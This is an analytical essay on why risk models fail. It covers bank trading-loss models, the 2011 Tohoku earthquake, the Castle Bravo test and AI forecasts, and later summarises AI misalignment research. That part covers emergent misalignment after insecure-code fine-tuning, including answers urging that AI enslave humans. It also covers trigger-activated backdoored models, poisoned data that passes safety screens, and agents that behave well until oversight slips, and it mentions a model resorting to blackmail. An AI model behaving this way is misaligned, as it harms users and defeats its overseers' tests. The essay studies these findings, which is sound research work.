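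| Bank | 2002–2006 | 2007–2008 | 2009–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 2 (8) | 16 (5) | 3 (15) |
| Bear Stearns | 0 (50) | 27 (13) | – |
| Credit Suisse | 3 (10) | 34 (5) | 0 (13) |
| Goldman Sachs | 4 (38) | 23 (25) | 6 (76) |
| JPMorgan Chase | 2 (13) | 11 (5) | 14 (76) |
| Lehman Brothers | 1 (13) | 4 (13) | – |
| Morgan Stanley | 0 (10) | 33 (25) | 6 (76) |

The first column should have been a warning. UBS went more than eight years without an exception, and under a correct model the probability of even eight such years is about two in a billion. But the Basel backtest only flags too many exceptions, so a bank with none is in the green zone. Some of the excess caution had innocent causes. Banks counted fees as trading income, which made large losses rarer, and a bank that slightly overstates its risk can avoid the penalty for exceptions. Even so, a model this far off in calm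 years is not measuring the risk it is meant to measure.

Lehman Brothers, whose bankruptcy in September 2008 set off the worst of the crisis, had fewer exceptions than expected in both periods. The backtest checks whether a bank measures its trading losses correctly, and a bank can do that and still owe far more than it can pay. The number of exceptions also doesn't show how large they were. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) studied daily records from five large American banks. One bank's loss on its worst day exceeded its limit by almost 40 times the limit's average size.

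### Why clusters point to the structure

Suppose a bank has ten exceptions in 1,000 days, exactly the 1% its model predicts, but all ten fall in the last 100 days. If exceptions were independent, the chance of this would be less than one in ten billion. The bank can't fix the model by moving its limit, because a limit high enough for the last 100 days would be much too high for the first 900. Similarly, no single rate could explain both the quiet months and the bad month in the earlier record of security incidents.

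This is close to what happened. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the banks' losses exceeded the limit on 0 to 0.4% of days before June 2007 and on 2.7% to 10% of days afterwards. Over the whole period, the rate at four of the five banks was not significantly different from 1%. An analyst who checked only the overall rate would have passed these four banks' models, although almost all of the losses above the limit came during the crisis.

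One test for clustering, the test of independence, compares the chance of an exception the day after another exception with the chance the day after an ordinary day. Both should be 1%. Over the whole period, all five banks clearly failed this test. But at the bank with exceptions on 10% of crisis days, the exceptions during the crisis were not noticeably clustered, so someone who looked only at the crisis would have concluded that the limit was simply too low.

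The banks' models lacked a way for today's turbulence to raise tomorrow's limit quickly. O'Brien and Szerszen compared them with a standard model that has one, known as GARCH:

σ²(tomorrow) = b₀ + b₁ σ²(today) + b₂ ε²(today).

Here σ² is the variance of the bank's daily result and ε is the amount by which today's result differed from the forecast. If b₁ and b₂ are zero, the variance never changes. This model used only the bank's past trading results. In the crisis it still had too many exceptions, but it had fewer than the banks' models, and its exceptions were not clustered.

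O'Brien and Szerszen also tested whether the banks had merely chosen too long a window, which would be a parameter error. Shortening the window of a historical simulation from two years to one made the number of exceptions slightly more accurate but did not reduce the clustering. This is good evidence that the fault was in the models' structure.

A 2002 study by O'Brien and Jeremy Berkowitz had already found the same pattern at six large American banks. The banks' limits were too cautious in normal times, and exceptions clustered after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. Regulators could have added a test for clustering after that study. Denis Pelletier's team at North Carolina State University later found that the regulators' tests still did not detect models that failed to follow large market swings (*Study Shows Bank Risk-Assessment Tool Not Responding Adequately to Market Fluctuations*,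 2009).

UBS also had too little price history for the securities on which it lost the most money. *Great UBS Mea Culpa* (2008), a summary of the bank's own account, says UBS used only five years of mortgage-security prices, from a period in which little had gone wrong. No statistical test on those prices could have revealed how the securities would behave when US house prices fell nationwide.

Credit Suisse announced in 2007 that it would raise the correlations between investments in its model, which is a change to the numbers. In the five years from 2009 it reported no exceptions, when a correct model would have produced about 13. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that American banks were too cautious again after the crisis, and Tran and Tran's *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis* found the same for seven international banks.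 The published counts can't show why, but we would expect this result if banks had raised their limits and kept the slow response.

### A magnitude 9 earthquake where the limit was about 8

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 struck off the coast of Tohoku, the north-eastern part of Japan's main island. The tsunami it caused left more than 18,000 people dead or missing and flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant.

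Japanese government seismologists had expected a large earthquake there, but not one of that size. They had divided the tectonic plate boundary into segments, each of which would produce its own earthquakes. For the segment off Miyagi, the prefecture nearest to the 2011 epicentre, they gave a 99% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 within 30 years. If that segment broke together with its neighbour, they expected about magnitude 8. Each one-point increase in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the 2011 earthquake released some 180 times as much as one of magnitude 7.5. It broke through several segments, over about 500 km.

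Two pieces of evidence seemed to support the limit. Written records going back about 400 years contained nothing much larger than magnitude 8 on that stretch. In 1980, Larry Ruff and Hiroo Kanamori had also shown that the greatest known earthquakes happened where a young plate was sinking quickly beneath another. The plate off Tohoku sinks quickly but is among the oldest on Earth, so it did not fit that pattern.

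The Sumatra earthquake of December 2004 had a magnitude of about 9.1, on a boundary where the 1980 pattern suggested a maximum of about 8. In 2007 Seth Stein and Emile Okal showed that the pattern largely disappeared when they used newer data, and in 2008 Robert McCaffrey argued that nobody could rule out magnitude 9 on any boundary of this type.

The other support was weak from the beginning, because a 400-year record has a 67% chance of containing no magnitude 9 earthquake even if one happens every 1,000 years on average. Seismologists could have pooled the records of similar boundaries around the world. Ten 400-year records would have only a 2% chance of containing none if all ten boundaries had that rate.

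They could also look further back. A court chronicle describes a tsunami that drowned about a thousand people near Sendai in 869. From the late 1980s, geologists found the sand it left up to several kilometres inland, with older layers of sand beneath it. In 2001 Koji Minoura and colleagues estimated that such waves came every 800 to 1,100 years and warned that more than 1,100 years had passed since 869. In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura raised the 869 tsunami at an official review of Fukushima Daiichi's safety.

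These deposits showed that the limit was wrong, but not by how much. A 2008 reconstruction put the 869 earthquake at about magnitude 8.4, which would have released only an eighth of the energy of the 2011 earthquake. Surveys after the 2011 tsunami found that its water had reached well beyond the visible sand, so earlier estimates based on sand were probably too low.

The error in the maximum magnitude came from the model's assumption that segments break alone or in pairs, rather than from a badly estimated parameter. An earthquake's magnitude depends on how large an area slips and how far, and one segment is too small to produce a magnitude 9. Seismologists had to give up the assumption before they could raise the limit.

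In 2008 the power company's engineers calculated that a type of earthquake known from elsewhere, of about magnitude 8, could cause a wave of up to 15.7 metres if it struck off Fukushima. The plant stood 10 metres above the sea, and the company had prepared it for waves of about 6 metres. The company asked for further study instead of building defences. A better risk model would have helped the towns along the coast, but the company could already see the danger to its plant from the existing model, without assuming a magnitude 9 earthquake.

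The idea that a stretch of fault has its own characteristic earthquake has also caused false alarms. At Parkfield in California, earthquakes of about magnitude 6 came every 22 years on average between 1857 and 1966. American seismologists estimated a 95% chance that the next would come before 1993, but it came in 2004.

### Castle Bravo and the lithium that was supposed to do nothing

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September.

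The bomb's fuel combined lithium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which splits when a neutron hits it:

lithium-6 + neutron → helium + tritium.

Tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, then fuses with the deuterium and releases most of the energy. The other 60% was lithium-7, which the designers treated as inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 as well:

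lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium + tritium + neutron.

This reaction makes extra tritium and releases a neutron that can cause further reactions. The additional fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel.

The designers had no earlier failure to learn from. The first large hydrogen device, in 1952, used liquid deuterium without lithium, so its success was no evidence about lithium-7. They could still have found the lithium-7 reaction on paper. It needs a neutron with about 2.5 million electronvolts of energy, a threshold that can be calculated from the masses of the nuclei, and the fusion of deuterium with tritium produces neutrons with 14 million. The historian Richard Rhodes reports that the group measuring lithium's reactions at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had used a technique that missed this one. The designers could have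 checked by listing every reaction that the available energy allowed, then firing neutrons from that fusion energy range at lithium-7 and looking for tritium.

This was a fault in the model's structure, even though the designers could have matched the 15 megatons by adjusting what they assumed about lithium-6. The adjusted model would have failed on a bomb with a different lithium mixture. A single match can be misleading even for a simple rule, such as assuming that all of the lithium burns equally well. That rule multiplies the usable lithium in Castle Bravo by 2.5 (from 40% to 100%), exactly the ratio of 15 megatons to the predicted 6. Castle Romeo, tested less than four weeks later, used natural lithium, of which only about 7.5% is lithium-6. The rule would have multiplied the original prediction of 4 megatons by about 13, but the bomb yielded 11 megatons.

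Designers expected the next test in the series, Castle Koon, to yield about one megaton. It yielded about a tenth of that, because neutrons from the first stage heated the second too early. If a designer had responded to Castle Bravo by multiplying every prediction by 2.5, the prediction for Koon would have been even further off.

### Signs that sound models share

In all four cases, people treated something as zero or nearly zero without measuring it. Rasmussen's team did this with fires, the banks with sudden changes in volatility, the seismologists with earthquakes that cross several segments, and the bomb designers with lithium-7. Three of the models also rested on records too short or too calm to test them, and for each of these a related case had already gone wrong: Davis-Besse in 1977, the banks in 1998 and Sumatra in 2004.

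These signs would be more useful if they were rare in models that work. Northstar's figures allow a rough count for seven banks, all of which had fewer exceptions than expected before the crisis. Four then had clearly too many. Morgan Stanley had 33 against an expected 25, which could be bad luck, since a correct model would produce at least that many 7% of the time. Goldman Sachs had about the right number and Lehman Brothers had too few. So three of the seven banks did not clearly fail in the way the sign seemed to predict. Because all seven showed the sign, its likelihood ratio here is 1, which means it does not help tell the failures from the others.

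There is no similar count for the other cases, which are well known because they ended badly. Reactor designers and seismologists have surely treated many other risks as zero and been right. In one case, physicists had to replace the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider more than once, but the conclusion that it was safe still held.

When a model shows these signs, it is therefore better to run a specific test than to reject the model outright. Such tests can cost little compared with the losses at stake. A bank can test for clustering with the daily records it already has, and a laboratory with a neutron source could have measured how lithium-7 reacts with neutrons before the bomb left for Bikini.

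## How predictions about AI have fared

There is no record of AI catastrophes to compare with a risk model, but every such model also relies on smaller predictions that people can already check, about how fast AI systems improve, what drives the improvement and how training changes their behaviour. Some predictions of this kind have failed. A failure may come from a wrong number or a missing process, and the size of the error rarely shows which. A better sign of a missing process is that two cases turn out differently when the model predicts the same result for both, because no change to its numbers can fit both.

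### Four questions about AI progress

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 people together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters with proven records, and others were experts in relevant fields such as AI or nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

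Three of the AI questions concerned scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

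| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the four outcomes were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but the experts' own probability for all four together would be only 0.2%. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that the experts' model was much better than the superforecasters' but still bad.

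Both figures are too extreme, because the outcomes were not independent. Faster progress in AI would raise the scores on all four questions. In the extreme case, where a single cause determines all four outcomes, the probability that they all occur equals the probability of the least likely one. That is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, a ratio of only 3.7.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose the experts saw a 50% chance of fast progress and the superforecasters a 25% chance, and both groups thought the four outcomes were impossible without fast progress and independent of each other if it happened. The probability of all four outcomes is then 1.6% for the experts and 0.2% for the superforecasters, a ratio of 8. We can't tell from the separate forecasts which assumption is right. The organisers of a future tournament could find out by also asking forecasters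 how likely a second surprise would be after a first.

### Why 20% can be a good forecast

Even a good forecaster may give the right answer a low probability when there are many possible answers. Suppose a forecaster divides the possible scores on a test into five ranges and gives them probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. If those probabilities are right, the forecaster will on average have given 26% to the range that contains the true score (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1²). The experts' average over the four AI questions was close to that, at 24.6%. With ten equally likely ranges, the expected average would be 10%, close to the superforecasters' 9.7%.

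A predictive check would instead use the probability of a score at least as high as the real one, which doesn't depend on how narrow the ranges are. The Olympiad figures are already close to this, because July 2025 was at the early end of the range of years and little probability could lie on earlier dates. Still, a perfectly calibrated person who gives each of 38 independent outcomes a 2.3% probability has a 59% chance of seeing at least one happen. Anyone who picks out the most surprising result afterwards should allow for that.

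The direction of the errors is more informative. On all four questions, AI did better than the forecasters expected or reached the result sooner. If the errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, all four would go this way one time in sixteen. But the errors share a cause, so they aren't independent, and the pattern is weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

On the climate questions, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which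 made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may be partly due to a general optimism about technology, which would be a poor reason to trust their model of AI.

### Too slow a rate or a missing process?

Some of the failed predictions about AI look like parameter errors. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU in March 2023, and its developers achieved this mostly by doing more of what they were doing in 2022. A forecaster whose model had the right structure could have predicted that score by assuming a higher rate of progress.

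The Olympiad is different because a forecast that only extended the trend of 2022 could not account for later changes in how developers trained and ran models. In late 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Within a span of a few months, developers gave models more computing power to use while answering and trained them with far more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested whether progress sped up when reasoning models appeared. On three of its four measures of capability, separate trends for reasoning and other models fit the data better than a single line.

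Epoch AI's fourth measure, which uses a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. The test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that have not been the focus of recent reinforcement learning. This result is some evidence for a new process, since a general rise in the rate of progress should have shown up there too. But it is one measure out of four, and Epoch AI offers the explanation only as a possibility.

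A more detailed forecast isn't necessarily a better one. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. A safety team should therefore compare its own model with a simple trend, even if it expects the trend to break one day.

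### Accuracy that says nothing about catastrophe

Accuracy on the early questions did not show whose views on catastrophe to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate overall.

This doesn't mean that AI optimists and pessimists are equally right, because most of the 38 questions could have the same answers under either view of catastrophe. The answers therefore have a likelihood ratio near 1 and barely favor either side. A person could predict benchmark scores perfectly and still know nothing about whether a very capable system would obey its developers. A later adversarial collaboration looked for questions that would separate the two camps.

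A slightly more informative question, though also about capabilities, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the odds will shift towards the experts by a factor of 9, but if he doesn't, they will shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 (0.99/0.91).

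### A bend in OpenAI's loss curve

Forecasts of AI capability often rest on a trend, and early in 2026 one of the main trends changed slope. The change became public in November, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presented OpenAI's internal record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use this measure to set shared safety standards.

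The measure is log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives a probability to the fourth. Averaging over all N tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text gives

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens).

A lower loss means better prediction. GPT-4o's was about 0.90, which corresponds to a typical probability of 41% for the correct next token (e^−0.90).

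In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. When the results are fitted with a line that bends once, loss falls by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Starting from GPT-4o's level, a year at the old rate would raise the typical probability a model gives the correct next token from 41% to 42%, and a year at the new rate would raise it to about 48%.

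Standard scaling laws suggest that progress should slow down instead. They relate loss to the computing power C used in training by a formula such as

L = E + A × C^(−α),

where E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing can remove, and A and α are constants. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the removable part shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each fall is smaller than the last. With a removable part of 0.40 that shrinks by a tenth a year, the falls are 0.040, 0.036 and 0.032.

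For loss to fall seven times faster under this formula, the logarithm of C has to grow seven times faster. If computing power had been doubling every year, it would now have to grow 128-fold (2⁷) a year. That is an enormous change even if C stands for effective computing power, which counts better data and methods as extra hardware.

### New slope or new process?

A single straight line is clearly the wrong model for the record, but that doesn't show that the scaling law is wrong, because the chart plots loss against dates and the law relates loss to computing power. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would be the most useful test. If all 13 models lay on one curve, the relationship would be unchanged and only the growth in computing power would have changed. If the 2026 models lay below the curve, OpenAI would have found a better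 way to turn computation into prediction.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of yearly recipes and yearly datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave the same benefit as 12 times more computing power, and better model designs gave the same benefit as 3.7 times more. At least at this small scale, a forecaster who tracks only hardware and model design would miss the larger of these two sources of progress.

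In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests that the steep fall could be a backlog of ordinary progress arriving in a few months. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, only that it should be the default explanation until a better one is found.

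According to the fitted slopes, loss fell by about 0.07 in the three and a quarter years before the bend and 0.12 in the nine months after it. That is roughly 0.05 a year over the whole period, and 0.16 a year after the bend. If OpenAI was only catching up, the yearly fall should return to about 0.05 once it has used up the backlog, but if it has found a lasting new source of progress, the fall should stay closer to 0.16. Another year of data would probably distinguish the two explanations, unless the next models bring a third change.

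Anthropic's record, which Kaplan (2026) published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives some support to the idea of catching up. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). One reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. METR now estimates OpenAI's speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, but a more precise estimate would not explain why the speed-up happened.

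The bend could also come partly from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the chart may not correct for this. If a new method splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by 11%, even for a model that predicts the code as a whole equally well. Such a change in 2024 could hide progress before the bend, which would make the early slope too shallow and exaggerate the ratio of seven, but it couldn't produce a sudden fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but reports that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

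### The same loss with different abilities

Predicting a model's ability from its pretraining loss alone is a structural mistake, because models with similar losses can differ in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Any formula based only on loss would give them about the same score. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, well below o3, and three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

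The missing variable is largely reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so doesn't affect pretraining loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the combined effect of reinforcement learning and other later improvements. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ability at a fixed loss rose about 52% as fast as ability at the frontier of those models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a regulator who limited only loss would at most halve the speed of progress, because the later improvements would continue.

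The same gap appears in the trends. Two indexes that combine many tests, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no change in pace when OpenAI's loss begins to fall faster. Techkoll reports that METR researchers suggested a possible explanation on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use a long answer, and progress in that skill can raise test scores while the loss hardly moves. If the balance between the two kinds of progress has shifted over time, the loss could start falling faster without test scores rising faster. This explanation modifies the idea that loss tracks ability to account for the mismatch. Researchers could test it by separately measuring how well models use long answers and checking whether progress there slowed when the loss began to fall faster.

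A trend that combines several companies can also hide which of them changed pace. Epoch AI's index for the industry's best models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separated the companies and traced the 2024 change to OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no change then, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Someone who saw only the leading model at each date might conclude that the pace of progress had doubled twice, to four times the original rate, when each of these two companies had doubled its pace only once.

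Many people attribute the speed-up at Anthropic to AI agents that help with AI research, a process that could speed itself up. But nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic is getting the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. Both explanations fit the same slope, but they lead to very different forecasts.

### A ruler with uneven marks

Even the unit of measurement can contain a structural error. METR's time horizon for an AI system is the time a skilled person needs to do a software task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. The usual calculation assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours.

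Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty changes with task length, without assuming the shape of the relationship in advance. Difficulty barely rose for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long and followed a roughly straight line elsewhere. An AI system whose ability improved steadily would therefore seem to leap ahead as it crossed that range, and a forecaster who projected the leap into the future would predict too much progress.

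Fithian's version also predicts held-out results better, so the extra flexibility isn't just fitting noise. The line is close to straight above 30 minutes, so the fault matters less for today's systems than for the history that forecasters use to judge how fast the horizon grows.

### Insecure code and its side effects

Predictions about behaviour are harder to score because few people write them down with probabilities. The clearest surprise so far comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They gave GPT-4o further training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help and the answer contained code with a security hole, without comment or explanation. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as one would expect.

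The fine-tuned GPT-4o also changed in ways unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used another AI model to score the answers for harm, and discarded incoherent answers. About 20% of the remaining answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent or illegal advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. When they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. They call this effect emergent misalignment.

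The experiment had three controls:

- Models trained in much the same way on secure code.
- Models trained to accept harmful requests, a procedure known as jailbreaking.
- Models trained on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security.

None of the controls became misaligned in a similar way. The third is the most informative because it used the same code but led to different behaviour. A risk model that predicts behaviour from the content of the code alone would predict the same result with and without the request. Betley and colleagues suggest that the missing variable is the apparent intent behind the training examples.

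The first findings, released in February 2025, reportedly surprised even researchers in the field. Before the release, the team showed researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real ones highly surprising. This is much better than asking people afterwards, when many will feel that they knew it all along. But a rating of surprise isn't a probability, so nobody can calculate from it how strongly the result counts against what researchers believed. A team that wants to score its own model should ask for percentages before it runs the experiment.

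### Unfiltered or misaligned?

The effect is real but uneven, and it was nearly absent in weaker models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave misaligned answers to less than a tenth of the main questions after the same training. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences full of numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The misalignment was strongest when the format of the questions resembled that of the training data. Other researchers got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time by training models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Training on wrong answers written by people also caused broad misalignment, but the models often became incoherent as well.

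A sceptic could say that these models became unfiltered rather than misaligned. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, some of it vile, and companies then train them to behave politely. Perhaps training on insecure code simply weakened the effect of that politeness training.

Two results count against the idea that training on insecure code wore out a filter. A worn-out filter should make a model behave like the jailbroken models, which complied with harmful requests but did not volunteer plans to enslave anyone. The models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicit harmful requests, yet gave malicious answers to innocent ones.

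Betley and colleagues also ran the experiment on a base model, which had no politeness training for the insecure code to undo. Training on insecure code again led to a high rate of misaligned answers, while training on secure code did not. Because the model answered everything with code, they had to present the questions as part of a web application, and they warn that insecure code and misalignment are hard to tell apart in this setting. The difference between the two kinds of training is therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

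The sceptic is still partly right, because a model can say that machines should rule without pursuing power. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and say that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity in such models that they call a "toxic persona" feature. Training on bad code strengthens it, and ordinary questions then activate it. On that account, the model has picked up the manner of a bad character, which is worse than if it had only stopped refusing harmful requests but much less serious than if it had formed a plan.

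### Which threat models the result strained

The result is the strongest evidence against risk models that treat each bad behaviour as separate. Such a model has one node for insecure code and another for dangerous advice, with no arrow between them and no shared cause, so it assigns the observed combination a tiny probability. Making either behaviour more likely in general would not fix the model, because it would then predict more of that behaviour in the controls too, and they showed almost none. Adding a common cause, like the one that links the five tests in the first section, would fix it, and the toxic persona is a candidate for that cause.

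Two familiar threat models, goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking, also fail to describe what happened. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that works in training but departs from what people want elsewhere. In reward hacking, it exploits loopholes in the way developers score it. Both involve a system that is good at getting something, but the fine-tuned models weren't getting anything. Cotra's story about Alex fits no better, because Alex hides its intentions until human control slips, while the fine-tuned models stated theirs when asked. A list of these three threat models was therefore incomplete, though the case doesn't refute any of them, since they concern other routes to harm.

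The link missing from the risk model can make the danger smaller as well as larger. If many kinds of bad behaviour share a cause, one careless dataset can produce all of them, but developers can also look for a single warning sign and fix a single fault. In one follow-up study, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared, and further training on a small number of harmless examples greatly reduced it. A risk model that only added a large new probability of disaster would leave out these defences.

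Ordinary testing can miss such a fault, though. Betley and colleagues also produced models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. However many tests were run without the trigger, their results would be equally likely from such a model and from a safe one, a likelihood ratio of 1.

In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A developer who relies on such a screen assumes that harmful behaviour comes from examples that look harmful. Measuring the screen's error rate on such examples would not test that assumption.

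## Finding evidence that separates rival models of AI risk

Suppose an AI agent passes a thousand safety tests. An analyst with an optimistic risk model expected this because safe agents pass, and one with a pessimistic model expected it because a dangerous agent would behave well until it was powerful enough to do otherwise. If both models give each pass the same probability, the likelihood ratio is still 1 after a thousand tests, so neither analyst has a reason to change their mind. Ba's agent, which switches models only when the rival's Bayes factor passes a threshold, would never switch because of such evidence.

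Even a slight difference between the probabilities that two models give an observation can add up over many observations. If a safe agent passes 99% of tests and a dangerous one passes 98%, each pass multiplies the odds that the agent is safe by only 1.01, but a thousand independent passes multiply them by about 26,000. Tests of a single agent are seldom independent, so the true figure would be far lower. Analysts also first have to find an observation to which their models give different probabilities, and people who argue about AI catastrophe have found this surprisingly hard.

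### Does the case for doom make predictions?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody can predict what a mature AI system will want if developers keep using anything like current training methods. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for ice cream that would have been hard to foresee. They argue that the system's preferences will almost certainly differ from ours, and that once it is powerful enough, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what it wants.

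*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) calls this closer to theology than to science. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the answer. They think a theory about training should predict something about the systems that exist now, and they find no such prediction in the book. They don't demand an example of a murderous superintelligence, which would be unreasonable.

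The closest thing to evidence that separates the rival models is a list of six kinds of bad behaviour in an online appendix. It includes a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that drove users to delusion. Yudkowsky and Soares say that we should expect such cases if AI systems have alien drives, but not if AI systems are easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that every behaviour on the list is rare and recognisably human.

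The list bears on three hypotheses: that niceness comes easily, that AI systems have alien drives, and that they have ordinary human failings. Suppose the list has a probability of 5% under the first hypothesis and 50% under each of the other two. It then favours each of those over easy niceness by 10 to 1, but doesn't help us choose between them. S.K., who answered the essay line by line on the forum LessWrong, offers a stranger case, GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which some Claude models shared. That might favour alien drives, although people have written plenty of mystical text for a model to imitate. S.K. also points out that human drives are not reassuring in a very powerful system, given what some humans have done. If that's right, whether the drives are alien or human matters less to the risk than either side suggests.

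Barnett and colleagues have a better argument about the mechanism. Evolution can only change the genome, which holds very little of the information in a brain and nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly, so they expect a much closer link between what developers train for and what they get. They compare training to raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest, where the child will very likely come to condemn it too.

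This gives a testable prediction, and the evidence on it is mixed. In Betley and colleagues' insecure-code experiment, the models' behaviour depended closely on the training data, but in a way that researchers had not foreseen.

### Weak systems as evidence about strong ones

Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues call this direct evidence against the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, who reply that an AI system's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives because developers trained it until it sounded friendly.

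Barnett and colleagues object that one could dismiss any good behaviour in this way. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they say, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They are right about the coworker, because we know from long experience that hardly any coworkers are poisoners. The cookies themselves have a likelihood ratio near 1, since a poisoner and a kind colleague would both bring them. Nobody has comparable experience of superhuman AI, so using the analogy means assuming the low prior that the two sides disagree about.

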